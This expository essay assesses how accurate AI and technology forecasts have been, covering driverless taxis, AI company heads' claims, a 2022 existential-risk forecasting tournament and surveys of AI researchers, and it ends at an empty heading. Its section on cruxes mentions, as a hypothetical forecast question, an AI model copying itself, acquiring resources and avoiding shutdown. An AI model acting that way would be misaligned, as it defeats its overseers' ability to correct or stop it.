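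Brooks's most serious problem is with his bolder prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks replies that its cars do not really drive themselves. Customer agents talk to passengers, other staff can instruct a car, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. In early 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, in which something looks like what he had ruled out but is not what companies had promised, and he wants to count these predictions as accurate.

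Brooks has a point about the promises, since companies in 2016 were describing cars that needed no help. Remote staff also add to the cost of each ride, and the amount matters for forecasting how quickly the service will spread. But his prediction was about a driverless taxi that could go where the passenger wanted. No one sits in the driver's seat of a Waymo, and the remote staff advise the car but do not steer it. A city planner who had relied on his date would have been unprepared for thousands of these cars.

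He is also inconsistent about what counts as driverless. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services like Waymo's, which use remote help. This doesn't hurt his record, because he expects that prediction to come true anyway. Applying the same rule to the 2032 prediction would make it wrong by about eight years. Tesla's supporters could stretch the definition in their own favor by counting its 2025 launch, with an employee in the passenger seat, as a driverless service. Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing down, before the outcome is known, how much human help a "driverless" car may have.

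### Forecasts by the heads of AI companies

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that many programmers use, so he had a large stake in the outcome and excellent information. The deadlines for the two predictions were September 2025 and March 2026.

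Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the first forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. In January 2026 a spokesperson said AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code across Anthropic, and some of its engineers said they no longer wrote any code by hand. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei's forecast was somewhat early for those companies, but much closer to the truth than most programmers would have guessed when he made it.

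The forecast was far too high for the wider economy. In late 2025 the developer-analytics company DX found that AI had written about 22% of the code that programmers at its client companies were adding to their products. Many companies write software slowly for good reasons, including security rules and old systems that few people understand. Amodei seems to have generalised from a workplace where everyone had the newest tools and strong reasons to use them. He knew from the inside what the tools could do, but not how quickly a bank or a hospital would adopt them.

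Even inside the laboratories, writing 90% of the code does not mean that AI does 90% of the work. If a team that writes 100 lines a day by hand keeps doing so while AI adds another 900, AI writes 90% of the code but has replaced none of the team's work. The figure also leaves out the time people spend deciding what to build and checking the result.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, are harder to score. In July 2020 Musk said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in under five years. In March 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025 AI systems could beat most people at many exams but still failed at a lot of ordinary office work, so both forecasts were wrong on any normal reading. Musk effectively conceded this in January 2026, when he said AI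 might become smarter than any single human by the end of 2026, and would do so no later than 2027.

Musk made the 2020 forecast as a critic who feared AI, three years before he founded his own AI company, xAI, and the 2024 forecast as its head. He was too early both times, even though his reasons for wanting people to believe him had changed, so selling AI products does not fully explain his errors.

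Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, words his forecasts more carefully. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. This was at least partly right for software companies, but there was little sign of it elsewhere by the end of 2025. The forecast would not count under Luu's rule for the futurists, because Altman said only that it might happen.

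In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems able to produce new insights. That was a good forecast, since AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Effects on the wider economy would not be a fair test of it, because a proof can be new and important without changing what any company sells.

Several larger forecasts are still open:

- Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.
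- Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.
- Altman said in January 2025 that someone would probably develop AGI before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.
- Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days". If that means 3,000, the date is late 2032.

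Altman has since said that AGI is not a very useful term, and people use it for different levels of ability. Unless he and his critics agree on a test before 2029, they may disagree about whether he was right, much as Brooks and Waymo's passengers disagree about the meaning of "driverless".

The heads of AI companies have forecast better so far than the carmakers. Amodei's forecast about code came roughly true at his own company, while Ford never built its planned car without a steering wheel. This is partly because a software company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, and a mistake in draft code rarely causes a death. Expert panels have generally expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies, but that doesn't necessarily make the panels more accurate. A forecaster who said in March 2025 that AI would write 5% of the code at Anthropic by September would have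 been much further from the truth than Amodei.

### The *State of AI Report*

Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies through his firm Air Street Capital, is a committed forecaster with an unusually open record. His *State of AI Report*, published every year since 2018, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the 69 graded so far, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. Predictions made in 2025 did worse than most, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

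The grades come with reasons, so readers can disagree with them. One 2020 prediction graded as a hit was that someone would produce the first AI model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The evidence was that Microsoft had demonstrated software for training models with up to 32 trillion parameters, which doesn't show that anyone had produced such a model. Another hit, from 2021, was that a small image-recognition model would match the best one while using a tenth as many parameters. The model cited as proof used about a fifth as many and was slightly less accurate. Marking both predictions as misses would lower the share of full hits to 45%. This is still careful self-grading compared with Kurzweil's, whose score fell by half or more when other people graded his predictions.

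According to its publishers, most of the missed predictions were wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between America and China within a year, but this took until about 2022. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model was also too early. Unlike Kurzweil, they counted both as misses.

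They did best on what AI companies would do, scoring 75% on ten predictions, and worst on investment and geopolitics, scoring 38% on four predictions each. The low investment score is a little surprising for an investor, but four predictions are too few to conclude much from.

Whether a prediction was for change or for no change mattered more. Five of the 69 predictions were that things would stay roughly as they were, for example that Nvidia's competitors would not seriously threaten its position, or that international rules for AI would remain voluntary. Four of these were hits and one was partly right, while only 45% of the other 64 were full hits. Tetlock's experts also predicted too much change, but these publishers say they choose unlikely events on purpose, because forecasting that nothing unusual will happen would score well without informing readers.

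The format of these forecasts also determines whether most of their errors are too early or too late. A prediction that something will happen within a year can only fail by being too early, and a "no earlier than" prediction can only fail by being too late. We therefore can't conclude from the direction of these errors alone that an investor is too optimistic or that Brooks is too pessimistic. Probabilities for a series of dates would reveal both kinds of error, but neither Brooks nor the *State of AI Report* gives them, and one of the report's nine open forecasts reads only "AGI 2027".

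## A 2022 tournament on AI and other catastrophic risks

Company heads and their critics mostly choose their own questions and seldom state probabilities. A 2022 tournament avoided both problems. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, had 169 people estimate probabilities for questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Superforecasters and domain experts took part in roughly equal numbers. The organisers called it the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where "existential risk" means a threat to the survival of humanity or civilisation. They wanted to find out who forecast best and whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

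### Stages and rewards

Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the organisers, explained the rules to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Next they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team saw what other teams had predicted and could revise once more. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

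Every participant answered questions about human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers set money aside to pay participants for accuracy in 2024 and 2030, as measured by a proper scoring rule. To reward persuasion, they had teammates vote on whose comments had been most useful and gave cash prizes to the winners.

The organisers couldn't pay participants for being right about extinction in 2100, so they also asked them to predict what superforecasters and experts would say about the long-run questions, and rewarded those who came close. Karger and his colleagues had earlier tested this method on 1,500 members of the public. People who tried to guess superforecasters' answers to short-run questions were about as accurate as people who were paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. However,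 the method can't correct an error that superforecasters share, because it rewards agreement with them. The long-run estimates below are participants' own beliefs, for which they received no reward.

The organisers wrote to laboratories, universities and think tanks, asked their professional contacts to spread the word, and picked experts from about 500 applicants. Karger calls these experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project.

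### Estimates of extinction

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for nearly every kind of catastrophe. These are the median estimates for 2100, and the expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those fields.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
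| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids or other natural causes lead to extinction | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups agreed about natural disasters, for which the history of asteroid impacts gives a usable base rate. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the experts were alarmed by every risk or bad at estimating small probabilities.

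The two groups also disagreed less about AI's abilities than about its effects. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters expected advanced AI but thought society would absorb it gradually.

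Four months of discussion changed few minds. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger puts little weight on the change because events in the news may have caused it. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Some of the arguments made little progress. In one that Karger recalled, an expert relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

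All of these numbers may depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public first gave a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. After the organisers showed them the probabilities of various rare events, they gave a median of one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a later version, several people just picked the lowest probability on the list. As of September 2024, the organisers had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities and would probably change their answers less.

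### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by a statistically insignificant 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

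The two groups nearly tied overall, but they differed greatly on AI. Four of the questions concerned tests of AI systems: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

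| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

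In all six cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Greenpeace's forecasts for renewable energy had the same weakness. The experts' forecast for the price of hydrogen was less than half the real price, so the AI results alone would have been a poor reason to trust experts on all new technology.

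The organisers also scored two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat either algorithm, much as Tetlock's political experts had failed to beat trend extrapolation decades earlier. The questions favoured the algorithms, since many were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen. For example, an algorithm that always predicts no nuclear war will score almost perfectly until one happens.

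Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than picking the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, an advantage over five times as large as the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

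### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

The biggest surprise among the 38 questions was how soon AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six problems for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems, enough for gold. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that in 2022 the superforecasters expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

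Two well-known AI thinkers had made forecasts about the olympiad even earlier, in late 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, expects progress to come in sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects it to be fast but smoother. They chose the olympiad because they wanted a near-term event on which these views would lead to different forecasts. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%.

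| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Brier score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 | 0.006 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 | 0.026 |

Yudkowsky, the most committed of the four, did best. But everyone in the table thought that AI would probably fail, and an uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

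The scores make the result look more informative than it is. Bayes' theorem shows how far it should shift a reader's trust. Gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally should now be 67% confident that Yudkowsky is the better guide to questions of this kind. It was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters'. A reader who had been 90% sure that the superforecasters were the better guide should still be 71% sure:

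(0.9 × 0.023) / (0.9 × 0.023 + 0.1 × 0.086) ≈ 0.71

Even this change may be too large, since people discuss the olympiad forecasts because the result was surprising. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave each of 38 unrelated events a 2.3% chance, at least one of them would happen 59% of the time, and critics could then call it an embarrassing miss. If AI had failed in 2025, the superforecasters would have had the best score in the table, but the result would have favoured them over the experts by a ratio of only 1.07.

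The four AI questions together are better evidence, but they are far from independent. The same improvement in language models raised the scores on all of them, so they are closer to one or two tests than four. If they were independent, the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged an earlier contest in which forecasters predicted the best AI scores on several tests up to 2025. They expected AI to solve about 13% of the MATH problems by June 2022, and it solved 50%. On MMLU they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. However, AI's ability to recognise images altered to fool it improved slightly less than they had predicted. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite the contest as an example of both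 AI experts and superforecasters underestimating progress. The tournament's participants could have learned from the contest's first results, which came out in the summer of 2022 while the tournament was running, but they still underestimated progress on the same two tests.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The first results did not help show whose views about the rest of the century deserve more trust, although the organisers had hoped they would. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate quarter did not consistently give higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

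The worried participants were no less accurate than the others, which counts against the popular argument that people fear AI because they have poor judgment in general. The results also count against another popular argument, that people who saw AI's progress coming have a record that supports their fears. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions and also gave higher estimates of AI risk, but the two groups differ in many other ways. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that even among the experts, those who expected more spending on AI training did not seem to differ much about risk from those who expected less.

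The correlation may be near zero because the two sides gave such similar answers to the short-run questions, so it does not show that they are equally likely to be right about extinction. The organisers compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that their median answers to these questions hardly differed. If the worried group gives an event a 62% chance and the unworried group gives it 60%, for example, the event happening would favour the worried group by a ratio of just 1.03. A score from only 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

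Karger compares the problem to standing near the start of a curve that may turn out to be flat or exponential, as forecasters of solar power were in 2010. With AI, a forecaster can also be right about the whole curve and still be wrong about extinction. Extinction would also require that AI systems acquire dangerous goals or people misuse them, and that governments and companies fail to stop this. A test of mathematical ability provides little evidence about these conditions.

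The next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030, and a few should show more clearly which group forecast better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, although it would depend on one man's opinion. The institute has also set up LEAP, a standing panel that forecasts AI progress more regularly.

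### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Some critics of the tournament thought its participants had failed to agree because they had too little time for each subject. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was not enough. The organisers tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that discussed only AI. They used a format called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

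Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptical" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. In this project, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

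The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. Most sceptics also attended sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

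| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, mainly for reasons other than argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had come out shortly before the project began. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error. The final medians still differ by a factor of more than 160, so a decision-maker who combines them will get very different answers depending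 on the method of averaging.

A small part of the gap came from the strict definition of catastrophe. Some sceptics thought AI might kill many people but would have difficulty killing everyone in remote places. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median forecast rose to 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group.

### Questions that might change their minds

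Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the risk. Most were due to be resolved by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the probability that the event in the question would happen, and then the risk of catastrophe if it did.

One of the best cruxes involved METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar body would conclude before 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But Karger says they gave this only about a 1% chance of happening. Their current estimate should equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If *x* is their estimate in the case where no such finding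 appears, then

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%

and *x* is about 0.09%. The sceptics were therefore willing to become ten times as worried, but they were almost certain that they would not have to. The concerned group thought the finding much more likely, and would worry less if several years went by without it. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

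The rest of the gap would remain, and the two sides mostly differed on which other questions mattered. The concerned group would learn most from research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and from whether two major powers went to war. The sceptics gave more weight to new lethal technologies and to real cases of AI systems seeking power. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term effects on the economy would not change either side's views much. For example, an AI system winning gold at an olympiad would change forecasts of AI's abilities without changing many people's minds about its dangers.

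Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. The organisers think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though conformity could also explain it.

### The organisers' explanation

The Forecasting Research Institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the idea that participants had not engaged enough or did not understand each other, because both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well. But the sceptics worked much harder than the concerned group, so this is better evidence that the sceptics had heard the case for concern than that the concerned group had heard the sceptics' case. The weak cruxes show that different expectations about events before 2030 explained little of the disagreement.

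The third explanation, different expectations about the longer term, fared better. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at over 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave a similar 30%. So some of the dispute is about when things might go wrong, although the thousand-year question covers much more than extinction, and the two groups may have had different outcomes in mind.

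The organisers' fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans appeared. The organisers found significant support for both the third and fourth explanations, but these describe the disagreement better than they explain it, because they leave open why one careful person trusts a long theoretical argument and another does not. The organisers raise the possibility that personality or motivated reasoning plays a part.

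### Were the experts advocates?

The tournament's experts included think tank researchers who study existential risk, and whose work would matter less if the risk were tiny. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have, and many of them consider AI one of the most serious threats to humanity. The concerned group in the follow-up had closer ties to a cause. Its members were recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk and also funded the study.

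But the tournament's experts also included AI researchers from industrial laboratories, whose employers would gain little from a reputation for endangering humanity. The selection of participants could have biased the estimates in either direction. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who joined may have been more worried than most superforecasters.

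The best evidence of bias comes from people who were strongly convinced that AI is dangerous. Karger and colleagues found that these people's forecasts were particularly extreme for the distant future but not the near future, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and who do so more freely when nobody can check the forecast soon. But the difference between near and distant forecasts could also arise without bias, because someone who thinks that only much more powerful AI would be dangerous will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain this way, but they could come from spending time mostly with people who agree.

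Participants who were better at predicting other people's estimates gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. The organisers are testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. For now, this result is weak evidence against the worried participants, because someone can misjudge what others think about AI and still be right about AI.

### Were base rates a commitment too?

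The superforecasters had little to gain from any particular answer about AI, but they had reputations for forecasting from base rates, a method that nearly always gives a low estimate when nothing like the event has happened before. It made their forecasts too low on the four AI questions, just as the IEA's assumption of constant additions made its solar forecasts too low. Even people with no money or cause at stake can find it as hard to give up the assumption that the world changes slowly as others find it to give up the belief that it is about to end.

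Base rates don't give a single answer, either. The concerned group's comparison with the large mammals is also a base rate, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arrived. The sceptics compared AI with earlier technologies and changes in society, most of which took decades to spread and killed relatively few people. Each group chose the comparison that fitted its view, and the choice accounts for much of the difference between 20% and 0.12%.

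Still, relying on a method is different from having a stake in the answer. The same caution that made the superforecasters miss the progress in AI made them more accurate than the experts about hydrogen and carbon capture. An advocate of rapid change would have done worse on those questions. The sceptics in the follow-up said in advance which findings would make them ten times as worried. If METR or a similar body reports such a finding before 2030, anyone can check whether the sceptics change their estimates as they said they would.

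## Surveys of AI researchers and the LEAP panel

The experts in the 2022 tournament had volunteered to spend four months debating catastrophes, so their views may not have been typical of their field. Other surveys have asked wider groups of researchers when machines will be able to do human work. A few of these can be used to compare people brought together by an interest in advanced AI with people who simply work on AI.

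### An AGI conference and the most-cited researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. One group had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford, and another consisted of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The reported dates are medians.

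| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference attendees | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

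The AGI enthusiasts' median date was ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' median. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, so some of that gap could be chance. The combined median of 2040, which people often quote as the view of "AI experts", is the same as the enthusiasts' median because they supplied 42% of the replies.

The groups differed more about consequences. On average, the conference attendees gave a 28% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be extremely good and a 24% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave 20% and 8%. People drawn to AGI therefore thought both extremes were more likely, giving them a combined 52%, compared with 28% among the most-cited authors.

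Response rates matter here because of *selection bias*, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't in a way that affects the results. Suppose 30% of a field expects AGI by 2040. If 40% of these people reply to a survey but only 10% of their colleagues do, the share of replies that say "by 2040" will be

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63

If people who hold a minority view reply to a survey much more often than others, their view can look like that of a large majority. This may have happened to some extent in Müller and Bostrom's survey, since the enthusiasts were more than twice as likely to reply as the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, refused to take part and told them that the questionnaire was biased. Self-selection also starts before a survey is sent, because people who think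 AGI is impossible rarely attend conferences about it.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated public predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The pattern was similar for old predictions that had already failed and for recent ones. The experts' predictions looked much like the non-experts'. But these experts had chosen to make public predictions, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic. AI Impacts later split the experts in the same collection into groups and found that people working on AGI expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did.

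### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts avoids the conference problem by inviting everyone who has recently published at leading AI venues, whatever they think about AGI. Its 2023 survey, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, received responses from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

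The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. Researchers had good reason to update on those systems, but a group with a firm view of the path to HLMI would probably have changed its forecast less. Unlike the IEA's solar figures, the survey forecasts showed no steady pattern of revision before 2023 that a reader could have used to correct them.

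The wording of the question had a much larger effect than the events of 2023. AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than in 2022 but 69 years later than the median for every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but that can't be the reason, because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The more likely reason is that people asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one that machines would take over last.

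Smaller changes to the question also affect forecasts. People asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% give earlier dates than people asked for the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the result by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, a shift at least as large as the gap between the enthusiasts and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Forecasts also differed by where researchers came from. In 2016, those from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

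Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the surveys also asked about nearer milestones. The 2016 respondents did fairly well on language. They expected AI to translate about as well as an amateur by 2024, which was roughly right, and to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which it could do by 2023. Their forecasts for mathematics were far too late. Their median date for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for American undergraduates, was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, where the top human score was 90. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three.

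AI researchers predicted dates for AI progress in mathematics that were decades too late. If simple self-interest had shaped their forecasts, the dates would have been too early, because researchers gain status and funding when people expect AI to advance quickly.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to fix several weaknesses of these surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The panel gets a new survey roughly every month for at least three years, and each question has written rules for deciding the answer. Experts are paid $2,000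 a year, plus prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Murphy and colleagues note that the people who replied to the 2016 AI Impacts survey had less experience and fewer citations than those who did not, and that such people tended to expect HLMI sooner. The institute checked LEAP for selection bias by comparing the people it had invited with those who took part. About 14% of invitees had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. When the institute gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, the main results barely changed.

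Reweighting can correct only for things the institute recorded, such as age or employer. If the economists who declined were more sceptical of AI than those who accepted, giving economists more weight would not correct for that.

The four kinds of experts gave very similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that working in the AI industry makes people expect faster progress, although only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for the five best-known companies. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress, and the public expected even less.

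The forecasts of AI company heads differ from the panel's much more than industry employees' forecasts differ from economists'. Several company heads had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The median expert on the panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2%. Company heads may know more than their employees, but they also speak to investors and aren't paid according to how accurate their forecasts are.

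One of the panel's answers also shows that a stake in the outcome does not always sway a forecast. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. The superforecasters gave the earliest date even though they had the most to lose. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by Good Judgment, the company that sells their services, objects to the word "bullish". Many of them, it notes, thought AI would win partly because the test has many questions on weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. The objection is fair, but it also serves the company's interests.

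### A vote share reported as a probability

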